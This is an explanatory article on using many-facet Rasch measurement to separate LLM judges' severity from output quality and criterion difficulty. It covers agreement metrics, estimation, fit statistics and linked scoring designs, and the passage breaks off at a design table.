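# Many-facet Rasch measurement of LLM judges: separating leniency from output quality, and the limits of a single human scorer

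## What is mixed together in a score from an LLM judge?

Many-facet Rasch measurement is a family of statistical models that use raters' scores to estimate, on a single scale, how good each piece of work is, how strict each rater is and how hard each scoring criterion is. Psychometricians built the models for examinations in which people mark essays, interviews or practical work. More recently, researchers have fitted them to scores from *LLM judges*, which are large language models (LLMs) prompted to score text from other AI systems. In both settings, a high score may come from good work, a lenient rater or easy criteria.

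### From prompt to score

An LLM judge scores *outputs*, which are pieces of text from the *system* being evaluated. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes the judge as an LLM whose prompt supplies criteria or a rubric for assessing another model's output. A rubric describes what earns each score. For example, the template in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) contains the instruction given to the system, the system's response, and the rubric text for one criterion. It tells the judge to write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then give an integer score from 0 to 4. The evaluator runs the template on every output, repeats this for any other criteria, and usually averages the scores. Because judges generate text with some randomness, the same output may get a 3 on one call and a 2 on the next. The experiment that used this template called each of two small judges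 30 times per output, for 1,000 outputs.

An LLM judge is cheaper and faster than a person, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* credits early work by Zheng with showing that strong judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls LLM judging the dominant way of evaluating language models. Some evaluators ask the judge only which of two outputs is better. The judge's general strictness then affects both outputs alike and cancels out, although this introduces other faults, such as a preference for whichever output comes first. The problem described here arises when the judge scores outputs on a scale.

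An evaluator usually reports a system's average score to describe the system, but the score also depends on the judge and the rubric. Mediocre outputs could average 3.8 out of 5 with a generous judge, or with a rubric that asked for little more than grammatical English. *Severity* is a rater's general tendency to give lower scores than other raters to the same work, and leniency is negative severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that two models of identical quality can receive different ratings because one rater is harsher. Criteria also differ in difficulty, meaning that high scores are harder to get on some than on others, whoever the rater is. Scoring more outputs and calling the judge more times per output will average away random variation but not severity or difficulty, because each of these pushes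 all the scores it affects in the same direction.

An examination that Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) analysed shows most clearly how much this can distort a result. A board that certifies histotechnologists (laboratory staff who prepare tissue samples) had 287 examinees, 15 items and 15 trained examiners. Each examinee met three of the examiners, in varying combinations, and could earn between 0 and 45 points. One examinee scored 25 and another 33. After the model adjusted for the examiners each had met, their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41 respectively on the model's scale. The standard errors were about 0.27, so this difference is too small to show that the first examinee was more able. But the adjustment had removed an eight-point gap, and with a pass mark of 30, the raw scores would have failed one of two people with almost the same estimated ability.

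### Examinees, items and raters

AI evaluation can use the vocabulary of examinations, though applying it requires one or two choices. A *facet* is a source of variation that has its own parameters in the Rasch model.

| In an examination | In AI evaluation | What the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Output, or the system that produced it | Quality |
| Item or task | Criterion in the rubric, or the prompt that the systems answered | Difficulty |
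| Examiner | LLM judge or human scorer | Severity |

"Rater" covers both entries in the last row, the LLM judge and the *human scorer*, a person who scores outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat each individual output as an examinee and each rating dimension, such as coherence or factual accuracy, as an item. They summarise a system by aggregating the estimates for its outputs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) assigns the same roles for machine-written summaries and analyses human and LLM raters separately.

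It matters whether the thing being measured is the output or the system. An examinee who writes three essays has one ability, and the essays are evidence about it. An AI system's outputs are evidence about the system in the same way, but most evaluations score outputs to learn about systems, so there is a further step from the estimates to the conclusion. The "item" is also ambiguous because it can be a prompt or a criterion. A prompt can be hard to answer well, which lowers the quality of every system's output, while a criterion can be hard to satisfy, which lowers an output's score without changing its quality.

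Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, distinguish between LLMs as examinees, as judges of other models' outputs, and as raters of text that people wrote. They argue that the usual check of such ratings against human "gold labels" can hide faults because it combines the examinee, the items and the rater into a single score.

### A one-point gap that correlation misses

Evaluators normally compare a judge's scores with human ones before relying on it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists the common measures: the percentage of identical scores, Cohen's kappa, and Spearman's rank correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges in two stages, in which 36 passed a correlation threshold of 0.80 and 27 of those then reached the top tier on kappa. To illustrate what such measures detect, suppose three judges score the same five outputs from 1 to 5.

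| Output | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Judges A and B put the outputs in the same order, ties included, and B scores every output exactly one point lower. Their Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all 1. Calculating Pearson's coefficient starts with subtracting each judge's mean from that judge's scores, which leaves −0.8, −0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2 for both judges and removes the whole difference in severity. Rank correlations also discard that difference, since they use only the order of the scores. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that, in general, adding a constant to one rater's scores or multiplying them by a positive constant leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged. On a real scale, leniency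 can lower the correlation a little, because a lenient judge who reaches the top category gives the same 5 to outputs of different quality, but nobody could work out the judge's leniency from that drop.

Cohen's kappa does react. It compares the observed share of identical scores, $p_o$, with the share $p_e$ that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each category:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

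A and B never give the same score, so $p_o$ is 0. Both use category 3 for two outputs in five, and A uses category 4 for two in five where B uses it for one. Chance agreement is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24, and kappa is −0.32, which should alarm an evaluator. But kappa is the same whichever judge comes first in the calculation, so it doesn't show which judge is more lenient. It also doesn't show the size of the gap. Judge C is two points below A, twice as far as B, yet kappa for A and C is −0.09, which looks better. This is because A and C share only one category, which lowers chance agreement to 0.08, so their observed agreement of 0 is closer to the chance level.

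Quadratically weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement by the square of its distance, repairs part of this. It gives 0.53 for A and B and 0.22 for A and C, so the larger gap at least gets the lower value. For two raters who differ only by a constant gap $d$, and whose scores each have variance $s^2$, the formula reduces to

$$\kappa_w = \frac{2s^2}{2s^2 + d^2}$$

The gap is squared, so its sign is lost. Its effect also depends on how varied the outputs are. If A had scored the five outputs 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5, with B again one point lower, the same difference in severity would have produced 0.79 instead of 0.53.

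Pass-or-fail criteria, which are common in rubrics, have the same problem in another form. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 verdicts in which the human scorer passes 50 outputs and the judge passes 60. Kappa is 0.400, and the correlation is 0.408 (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are equal on two-valued data). The judge's ten extra passes are worth knowing about, but they show up only as a difference of 0.008 between kappa and the correlation. Swapping the numbers of wrongly passed and wrongly failed outputs makes the judge stricter than the human but leaves both coefficients unchanged. Precision and recall do change, which is a good reason to report them.

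Real examiners produce the same pattern. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes compared pairs of trained examiners who had marked the same essays on a four-level scale in TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language. Examiners 13 and 03 shared 21 essays. Their scores correlated at 0.66, but they gave the same level only five times, and weighted kappa was 0.22. Examiner 03 gave the higher level in all 16 disagreements, and the gap averaged just over one level per essay. Another pair with a correlation of 0.77 also had a kappa of 0.22, and a pair with a correlation of 0.53 had a kappa of 0.20. Kappa was about equally poor whether or not the two examiners broadly agreed on which essays were better.

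An obvious way to measure a judge's leniency is to subtract the human mean score from the judge's. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports this signed difference alongside the correlations for two small judges, and finds both lenient. Subtraction works well enough when two raters have scored the same outputs on the same criteria, and evaluators could report it far more often without extra work. It stops working when raters have scored different outputs, because the difference between the means then includes any difference in quality. It also understates severity when scores pile up at the end of the scale. Both cases require a model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) calls correlations "location-blind" and argues that severity decides whether people are treated fairly once scores carry absolute consequences, as with a pass mark. The LLM judges in that study differed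 widely in severity while correlating about equally well with human scores.

### Where the model comes from

Doctors call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves, and *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* traces the observation that examiners differ in severity back to William Osler in 1913. The statistical work began in 1960, when the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for tests with right and wrong answers. It defined a person's ability and a question's difficulty in terms of each other, which made it possible to compare people who had answered different questions. Later work extended the model to answers that earn partial credit. Proposals for adding further facets appeared around 1970, but John Michael Linacre gave the first full statement of the many-facet model, with a parameter for each rater's severity, in 1989.

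Language testers quickly adopted many-facet Rasch measurement. Eckes, in the Council of Europe chapter, describes it as the methodological cornerstone of the descriptor scales in the Common European Framework of Reference, which defines the levels A1 to C2. In medicine, *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) applied it to the clinical examination for membership of the United Kingdom's Royal Colleges of Physicians, using 142,030 marks given by 1,259 examiners to 10,145 candidates. Two examiners watched each candidate at each of seven tasks. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* reports that differences in stringency accounted for 12% of the variability in these marks. It also cites a 2008 study of a communication-skills examination in which stringency accounted for 44% and the students' ability for about 10%. These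 shares depend on the examination and on how well its examiners were trained, so neither stringency figure transfers to LLM judges, but the 2008 study shows that examiners' stringency can affect marks more than the ability being tested.

How much of this applies to AI evaluation depends on two questions, which the invented judges above can illustrate. The first is which scoring plans make it possible to separate quality, severity and difficulty at all. If A had scored five outputs from one system and B five outputs from another, their scores could be exactly those in the table, and an evaluator could not tell from them whether the systems differ by a point or the judges do. The second is how much of the separation is still possible when only one person has scored the outputs. If A and B had scored the same outputs and B were that person, the one-point gap between them would be clear, but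 it would fit a lenient judge and a typical human scorer just as well as a typical judge and a severe human scorer.

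## How does the many-facet Rasch model separate quality, severity and difficulty?

The many-facet Rasch model places the output, the criterion and the rater on one scale and predicts the chance of each possible score from the distances between them. An analyst then looks for the positions that make the raters' scores most likely, without needing to know the quality of any output beforehand.

### From yes-or-no answers to rated criteria

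Rasch's original right-or-wrong model had only two facets, people and questions. To carry it over to AI evaluation, suppose that one rater passes or fails outputs on several criteria. Output $n$ has quality $\theta_n$, criterion $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, and $P$ is the probability of a pass:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_n - \beta_i$$

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass, measured in *logits*. If an output's quality equals the criterion's difficulty, the difference is 0 logits and a pass is as likely as a fail. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.72.

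Most rubrics use more than two scores. In 1978 Andrich extended the model to ordered scores by applying the same idea to each step up the scale. The extended model compares a score of $k$ with the score below it, $k-1$, and gives that step a *threshold*, $\tau_k$. A scale from 0 to 3 has three steps and so three thresholds.

Linacre then added a term for the severity $\alpha_j$ of rater $j$:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

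Here $P_{nijk}$ is the probability that output $n$ gets score $k$ on criterion $i$ from rater $j$. Severity, like difficulty, has a minus sign, so higher severity means lower scores. Some analysts reverse the sign and report leniency, so it helps to check which of the two a published table reports. A pass-or-fail scale has only one threshold, which is 0 by convention.

Suppose two judges score an output of quality 1.0 on a pass-or-fail criterion of difficulty 0.2. The lenient judge has severity −0.5 and the severe judge has severity 0.8. The model subtracts difficulty and severity from quality, which gives 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3 logits for the lenient judge and 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.0 logits for the severe one. The formula $1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns $x$ logits into a probability, so the output has a 0.79 chance of passing with the lenient judge and a 0.50 chance with the severe one.

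On a longer scale the log-odds add up from step to step. Score 0 has a weight of 1, score $k$ has the weight

$$\exp\sum_{s=1}^{k}(\theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_s)$$

and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. If the same criterion had scores from 0 to 3, with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the two judges would score the output as follows.

| Score | Probability, lenient judge | Probability, severe judge |
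|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Expected score | 2.24 | 1.50 |

The equation assumes that severity is additive, meaning that a rater takes the same number of logits off every output on every criterion. The effect on scores still varies. On the pass-or-fail criterion, an output of quality 4.0 would pass with probability 0.99 with the lenient judge and 0.95 with the severe one. The gap in pass rates has shrunk from 0.29 to about 0.03, although the severities are the same, because both judges pass nearly everything this good. Subtracting one judge's mean from another's therefore understates the difference in their severity when most scores are near the maximum. Real judges may not be additive even in logits, which an analyst can test by adding an *interaction* term for particular pairs, such as one judge and one system.

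The model also assumes that all raters share the same thresholds, that their scores respond equally sharply to differences in quality, and that all the criteria measure a single kind of quality. Raters must also be independent, meaning that once quality, difficulty and severity are known, one rater's score should not help to predict another's. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of the manual for Linacre's program Facets, describes each rater as an independent expert and contrasts this with a "scoring machine". An LLM judge is closer to a scoring machine, and thirty calls to one judge are not equivalent to ratings from thirty independent experts.

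### How disagreements reveal severity

Suppose the lenient and the severe judge both pass or fail the same outputs on one criterion. Outputs that both pass, or both fail, carry no information about which judge is stricter. For the rest, write $P_L$ and $P_S$ for the chances that the lenient and the severe judge pass a given output. The chance that only the lenient judge passes it is $P_L(1-P_S)$, and the chance that only the severe judge does is $P_S(1-P_L)$. Dividing one by the other gives

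$$\frac{P_L(1-P_S)}{P_S(1-P_L)} = \frac{e^{\theta_n-\beta_i-\alpha_L}}{e^{\theta_n-\beta_i-\alpha_S}} = e^{\alpha_S-\alpha_L}$$

Quality and difficulty cancel in the ratio between the chance that only the lenient judge passes an output and the chance that only the severe judge does. For the output of quality 1.0, these chances are 0.393 and 0.107. For an output of quality −1.0, they are 0.292 and 0.080. Apart from rounding, the ratio is 3.67 both times, or $e^{1.3}$, where 1.3 logits is the difference between the judges' severities. The analyst can therefore pool outputs of different quality and count how often each judge is the only one to pass an output. If the judges disagree on 140 outputs and the lenient judge passes 110 of them, the estimated difference is $\ln(110/30) = 1.30$ logits, with a standard error of about 0.21.

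The same cancellation works for the other facets. Analysts can compare two outputs scored by the same raters on the same criteria without knowing how severe those raters were. They can also compare two raters who scored no outputs in common, provided that other raters' scores link the two. Rasch's followers call this property measurement invariance or specific objectivity, and it holds only to the extent that the data fit the model.

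Raters with similar average scores can differ in severity, as Eckes's analysis of TestDaF essays in the Council of Europe chapter shows. Rater 10's scores averaged 3.48 and Rater 14's averaged 3.45, but their estimated severities were −1.02 and 1.83 logits. Other raters' scores for the same essays showed that Rater 10 was lenient but had weaker essays to mark.

The same cancellation means that the model can separate quality from differences between raters, but not from an error that all the raters share. If both judges overrate long answers by the same amount, the excess affects their scores exactly as higher quality would, so it drops out of the comparison of severities and ends up in the estimates of quality. The model's estimates will then indicate, with some confidence, that long answers are better.

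### Why totals are enough

For pass-or-fail scores, write $x_{nij} = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a fail. The probability of the whole set of scores depends on them only through the sum

$$\sum x_{nij}(\theta_n-\beta_i-\alpha_j) = \sum_n \theta_n R_n - \sum_i \beta_i S_i - \sum_j \alpha_j T_j$$

where $R_n$ is the number of passes that output $n$ received, $S_i$ the number of passes on criterion $i$, and $T_j$ the number that rater $j$ gave. Two sets of scores with the same totals, from the same plan of who scored what, lead to identical estimates. Statisticians call such totals sufficient. With longer scales, the thresholds also require the number of times that raters used each score. The best-fitting positions are those at which every total that the model predicts equals the total in the data.

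An output's total score can be interpreted only by taking into account which raters gave it. In the histotechnology examination that Linacre and colleagues analysed, two examinees both scored 25, but one was estimated at 0.43 logits and the other, who had more lenient examiners, at −0.19. The difference could be due to chance, though the paper remarks that it might alarm an examining board.

Sufficiency also means that the quality estimate leaves out information an evaluator may care about. Two outputs judged by the same raters on the same criteria get the same estimate if each earns eight passes out of ten, even if one failed the two hardest criteria and the other failed the two easiest. The second pattern is more surprising, but the difference appears only in the fit statistics.

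### Where the zero comes from

Even if every rater scores every output on every criterion, the scores do not fully determine the positions. Adding 1 to the quality of every output and 1 to the severity of every rater leaves every predicted score unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the equation. Offsetting shifts are also possible between quality and difficulty, and between difficulty and the thresholds. The analyst therefore has to choose an *origin*, or zero point, by convention.

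The usual convention is to centre every facet at zero except the one being measured. Eckes set the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero, made the thresholds sum to zero, and left the examinees free. The Winsteps documentation compares this choice of zero point to measuring mountains from sea level. Another option is to fix one rater at zero and measure the other raters relative to that one.

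In the example, the severities of −0.5 and 0.8 average 0.15, so centring moves them to −0.65 and 0.65. If the only criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, centring moves that to 0, and the output's quality changes from 1.0 to 0.65. The lenient judge still produces 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.3 logits and the severe one 0.65 − 0.65 = 0. The data determine only the difference of 1.3 logits between the two severities. If one of the judges were a human scorer, centring would still put zero halfway between the two, which would not be evidence that the right standard lies there.

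### Estimating the positions

Facets uses *joint maximum likelihood* to estimate all the positions together. As Winsteps' *Estimation considerations* explains, the program starts from reasonable values, then updates each position as though all the others were correct. It repeats this until no position changes by more than a small limit, at which point the predicted totals match the observed ones.

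The method has a bias that can be severe in small designs. With two pass-or-fail scores per output, it estimates the difference between the scores' difficulties at twice its true value, and it does the same to the difference in severity between two judges scoring one criterion. If only one judge passes an output, its total is 1, and the program places its quality midway between the judges' severities. The lenient judge's log-odds of passing it are then half the estimated difference in severity. But among the disputed outputs in the data, the log-odds that the lenient judge is the one who passed the output are $\ln(110/30) = 1.30$, which is the whole difference. The program makes half its estimate equal 1.30, so it reports 2.60. *Estimation considerations* notes that the bias is usually smaller than the standard error in larger designs. An analyst can measure it by simulating data from the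 estimates, fitting the model again, and seeing how far the new estimates spread out. Scoring more outputs doesn't remove the bias because, as *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* explains, each new output adds another unknown.

Conditional methods avoid the problem by working from the pattern of scores given each output's total, as the count of disagreements did. *Marginal maximum likelihood* instead treats the outputs' qualities as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over that distribution to estimate severity and difficulty. It then estimates each output's quality. The R function *fit_mfrm* uses this method by default, and its documentation advises treating standard errors from the joint method as exploratory. The drawback of the marginal method is that the assumed distribution may not fit the outputs. If half of them come from a strong system and half from a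 weak one, their qualities may cluster around two values, which a single normal curve would describe poorly. Linacre prefers the joint method because it tolerates irregular scoring plans and missing scores.

*Bayesian estimation* puts a prior distribution on every unknown, including the severities, and reports averages over the values that remain plausible given the scores. It is slower but more stable when a model has many parameters. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, tested it on simulated data with only 30 examinees, 3 tasks and 5 raters. The typical error was 0.09 for severity and 0.23 for ability, on a scale where abilities had a standard deviation of 1. They drew the true values from the same distributions they used as priors, so real data would probably give somewhat larger errors.

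Maximum likelihood methods that estimate each output's quality directly have no finite estimate for an output with the top score from every rater on every criterion, because a higher quality always makes those scores more likely. Outputs with only bottom scores have the same problem in the other direction. Eckes found nine examinees of each kind among about 300. A program can leave such cases out, or assign a finite value by treating the total as slightly less extreme. Marginal and Bayesian methods give a finite estimate, but the distribution they assume determines how far it lies from the estimates for other outputs. Evaluations of strong systems by lenient judges will produce many outputs with only top scores, and these, like the outputs that both judges passed, add nothing to the comparison of severities.

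Scores that are too regular cause the same problem. If the severe judge never passed an output that the lenient judge failed, the count of disagreements would be 140 to 0 and the estimated difference would be infinite. The invented judges who differed by exactly one point on every output would also have no finite estimate. The model needs some randomness because it measures distance by how often raters contradict the general pattern. *Estimation considerations* recommends at least 30 scores for each rater, output or criterion, and at least 10 for each category of the scale, for reasonably stable estimates. An LLM judge easily reaches 30 scores, but an output seldom does. The examinees whose estimates Eckes lists had six ratings each and standard errors of about 0.8 logits, while the raters' standard errors were 0.15 to 0.30. Severity is often measured more precisely than quality, and conclusions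 about quality are safer for a system, averaged over many outputs, than for a single output.

### Fair averages

Few readers think in logits, so analysts often convert the estimates back into scores. The *fair average* of an output is its expected score under the model, given a rater of average severity and a criterion of average difficulty. In the example with scores from 0 to 3, the output's expected score from a rater of average severity (0.15) is 1.89. The mean of the two judges' expected scores is slightly lower, at 1.87, because the relation between logits and scores is curved.

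One TestDaF examinee was scored by the two most severe of the eighteen raters. The examinee's raw average was 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair average, which adjusts for rater severity, was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Another examinee was scored by one severe and one lenient rater, who disagreed by two levels. Their errors cancelled, so the raw average was 3.83 and the fair average 3.88. Across all examinees the raw and fair averages correlated at 0.96, yet the adjustment would have moved 53 people (17.3%) to a different level, 41 of them to a lower one.

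A fair average is fair only relative to the raters in the analysis. Winsteps' *Fair average* warns that Facets assumes the average rater is at the required standard. If every judge in a panel is generous, the fair averages will be too high, and an analyst can't detect this from the scores alone. An analyst with outside evidence of the panel's leniency can enter a correction by hand. Facets can base fair averages on either the mean of each facet or its zero point, as Winsteps' *Fair averages based on = Mean* explains. An examination board that has set its pass mark at zero logits may want to use the zero point when it compares raters.

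### What fit and separation can detect

Fit statistics measure how far a rater's scores stray from the model's predictions. For each score $x$, the model supplies an expected value $e$ and a variance $w$, and the standardised residual is $z = (x-e)/\sqrt{w}$. *Outfit* is the plain average of $z^2$ over the rater's scores. *Infit* weights each one by its variance:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum z^2 \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum w z^2}{\sum w}$$

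The infit and outfit mean-square statistics both have an expected value of 1. Values above 1 mean the scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and values below 1 mean they are too predictable. Linacre suggests accepting values between 0.5 and 1.5, while some other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

Suppose a judge scores 40 outputs that each have a 0.5 chance of passing, then fails one that had a 0.98 chance. Each of the 40 has $z^2 = 1$, whether it passed or failed, but the last has $z^2 = 49$. Outfit rises to 2.17 while infit stays at 1.09. Outfit is therefore good for finding single unexpected scores, such as when a judge misreads one output, and infit is better for finding a judge that is erratic throughout.

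Neither statistic measures severity. The most severe TestDaF rater had an infit of 0.93 and the most lenient 0.94, both close to ideal. Nor can either statistic detect a fault that all the raters share, because the predictions come from the same scores and already contain it. Low values have several possible causes. Eckes mentions raters who overuse the middle of the scale, raters who give similar scores on every criterion, and pairs of raters who consult each other.

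Analysts have often read a low infit as a sign of *centrality*, the habit of giving middling scores. Jin and Eckes, in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, simulated 25 raters with known degrees of centrality. When the criteria differed moderately in difficulty, infit correlated with centrality at −0.71. When the criteria were further apart the correlation vanished, and at the widest spacing it reversed to 0.60. This happens because a rater who gives the middle score on both a very easy and a very hard criterion is far from the model's prediction on each, which raises infit. The correlation between a rater's residuals and expected scores was a much better indicator, correlating with centrality at −0.98 in all three conditions. The standard deviation of each rater's scores also correlated with centrality at −0.93 or stronger. For a judge suspected of giving nearly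 everything the same mark, the standard deviation is more trustworthy than infit.

*Separation reliability* describes a whole facet. It is the share of the variance in the estimates that is not measurement error:

$$R = \frac{\text{observed variance} - \text{error variance}}{\text{observed variance}}$$

A high separation reliability is desirable for outputs, because it means that the scores distinguish better outputs from worse ones. For raters, it means that they differ reliably in severity and so are not interchangeable, which is the opposite of what "reliability" usually suggests about raters. The TestDaF raters had a value of 0.98 despite extensive training.

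The reliability statistic does not show whether the differences in severity are large enough to matter. LLM judges can score thousands of outputs, which makes the standard errors of their severity estimates very small. If the true severities had a standard deviation of only 0.05 logits and the standard errors were 0.01, reliability would be 0.96, although a difference of 0.05 logits changes a pass rate by about one percentage point at most. The spread of severities, in logits or fair averages, is more useful.

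### More flexible models

The basic equation lets raters differ only in severity. The most common extension replaces $\tau_k$ with $\tau_{jk}$, so each rater has its own thresholds. The model can then represent a judge that readily gives a 4 but hardly ever a 5, as well as one that gives both freely. Analysts can also set separate thresholds for each criterion, or for each combination of criterion and rater, but the number of scores required rises quickly.

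Linacre and colleagues fitted the histotechnology data with a common scale and with separate thresholds. With separate thresholds, the standard deviation of the examiners' severities doubled from 0.24 to 0.47 logits, so the common scale had made the examiners look more alike than they were. The examinees' rank order under the two models correlated at 0.998, compared with 0.976 between the raw scores and the common-scale estimates. Almost all of the benefit for the examinees therefore came from the single severity term. A board that wants to study its examiners has more reason to use separate thresholds than one that only wants to grade examinees.

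Jin and Eckes use a simpler version, in which one number per rater stretches or compresses a shared set of thresholds. Stretching them widens the range of quality that gets a middling score, so this number measures centrality directly. In earlier work with the same model, Eckes and Jin found that allowing for centrality changed examinees' ranks by an average of about five places in a writing test and three in a speaking test.

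Uto and Ueno go further and let raters differ in consistency as well. With the symbols used above, their model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = a_i c_j(\theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_{jk})$$

where $c_j$ is the consistency of rater $j$ and $a_i$ is the discrimination of task $i$, meaning how sharply scores on it respond to quality. A rater with low consistency gives different scores to work of similar quality. The rater's thresholds capture *range restriction*, the overuse of a few categories. For example, Uto and Ueno asked one rater to give a 2 or a 4 to more than half of the essays. The estimated threshold for a 4 came out below the threshold for a 3, so there was no level of quality at which 3 was that rater's likeliest score. The model also needs another convention, because doubling every $c_j$ and halving every $a_i$ changes nothing. Uto and Ueno fix the product of the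 discriminations at 1 and assume a distribution for ability.

### Changing the model or questioning the data

Most statisticians would choose whichever of these models describes the data best, but the Rasch school objects to this. The *Brief Explanation* says that "the latent variable is the truth", and that scores that don't fit the model give a distorted picture of that variable. Such scores may still show that the scoring key was wrong or that the students were not trying, but the remedy is to investigate them rather than add parameters until they fit.

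The Rasch model treats raters as equally consistent because, once they differ in consistency, quality no longer cancels when two of them are compared. Suppose the severe judge in the example has a consistency of 0.5 and the lenient judge 1. An output of quality 1.0 still has a better chance of passing with the lenient judge. But an output of quality −2.8 has a 0.08 chance with the lenient judge and a 0.13 chance with the severe one, because the severe judge's verdicts are noisier. Which judge is stricter now depends on the output, so "1.3 logits more severe" no longer describes the difference between them. Totals are no longer sufficient either, since a pass from a consistent judge counts for more than a pass from an erratic one. Under the Rasch model, anyone can see why two outputs with the same scores from the same judges get the same estimate, whereas in a model that lets consistency vary,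 the estimate also depends on weights the analyst has inferred from the data.

The opposing argument is that raters do differ in these ways, and that ignoring the differences makes estimates of quality worse. When Uto and Ueno simulated panels in which 60% of the raters gave many random scores, the typical error in ability was 0.18 with their model and 0.26 with a Rasch model that had rater-specific thresholds. They also had 34 students mark each other's essays, and checked how well ability estimates from different sets of raters agreed. With five ratings per student, the correlation was 0.65 for their model, 0.62 for the Rasch model and 0.60 for plain averages. With ten ratings, the first two were nearly equal, at 0.77 and 0.76. These gains are modest and probably slightly overstated, because the rater parameters were estimated from the full data set, including the ratings that the test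 then compared. With few scores per rater, the error added by estimating extra parameters can also outweigh the better fit.

The Rasch school treats misfit as a fault to find, and the case for this is stronger when the evaluator can act on the fault. With LLM judges, the evaluator can often rewrite a judge's prompt, or drop the judge, and rescore every output the same day. An examination board can't ask its examiners to mark everything again, so it has good reason to extract what it can from erratic scores. The case for the Rasch approach is also weaker for human scores that were collected years ago and can't be replaced.

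The October 2026 version of the R package mfrmr, described in *Estimation and Diagnostics for Many-Facet Measurement Models* (Komuro, 2026), makes it easy to try both the basic model and an extension in which discrimination varies across one chosen facet. If both models put the systems under evaluation in the same order with similar gaps, the choice between them matters little. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how much weight each judge deserves, and the evaluator should find out why the judges differ in consistency before reporting the ranking.

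## Which scoring designs make the separation possible?

Counting the disagreements between two judges shows which is stricter only if both scored the same outputs. Many scoring plans lack this overlap, and in some of them, no amount of data can distinguish a lenient judge from one that was given better outputs to score.

### Judges with no outputs in common

Suppose judge A scores only outputs from one system and judge B scores only outputs from another, on the same criteria. Take any estimates that fit their scores, then add a constant $c$ to B's severity and to the quality of every output that B scored. The log-odds for each of B's scores become

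$$(\theta_n + c) - \beta_i - (\alpha_B + c) - \tau_k = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_B - \tau_k$$

The constant cancels, and A's scores don't involve any of the changed parameters, so every predicted probability is unchanged and the new estimates fit exactly as well as the old ones. This is true for any value of $c$ and for each score separately, so collecting more scores under the same plan doesn't help.

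For example, suppose judge A passes 70% of the first system's outputs, judge B passes 50% of the second system's, and all outputs from the same system are equally good. On a criterion of difficulty 0, quality minus severity is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ logits for the outputs A scores and 0 for those B scores. Several explanations predict these same pass rates. The judges could be equally severe and the first system 0.85 logits better, or the systems could be equally good and B 0.85 logits more severe. The second system could even be 1 logit better, with B 1.85 logits more severe.

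Data are *connected* when their overlaps rule out such shifts, leaving only the origin of the whole scale to be chosen. Disconnected data fall into separate subsets, and each additional subset adds an unknown constant. Comparisons within a subset are still sound. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, another page of the Facets manual, gives an example in which students 1 and 2 belong to one subset and student 11 to another. Student 1's estimate is 2.34 logits above student 2's, which is a real difference. It is also 0.54 logits above student 11's, but that difference is meaningless because the program has reported one of infinitely many equally good solutions.

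The manual adds that disconnection does not affect standard errors or fit statistics, so an analyst who ignores the program's warning about subsets will find nothing wrong in the rest of the results. Marginal and Bayesian estimation can make the problem even harder to notice because they give a single answer even when the data are disconnected. If they assume that all the outputs come from one distribution, and each judge has scored many of them, they will attribute nearly the whole gap in pass rates to severity. This would be reasonable if the evaluator had divided the outputs between the judges at random. But if A scored a strong system and B a weak one, the analysis would attribute the strong system's advantage to leniency on A's part.

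### Crossed, nested and linked designs

In a *crossed design*, every rater scores every output on every criterion. In a *nested design*, each rater scores a separate set of outputs, as A and B did above. Linked designs lie between the two. The table shows which of three judges score each of six outputs under four plans.

| Output | Crossed | Nested | Chain | Common linking set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
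| 1 | A, B, C | A | A | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C | A | A, B | A |
| 3 | A, B, C | B | B | A |
| 4 | A, B, C | B | B, C | B |
| 5 | A, B, C | C | C | B |
| 6 | A, B, C | C | C | C |
| Scores per criterion | 18 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

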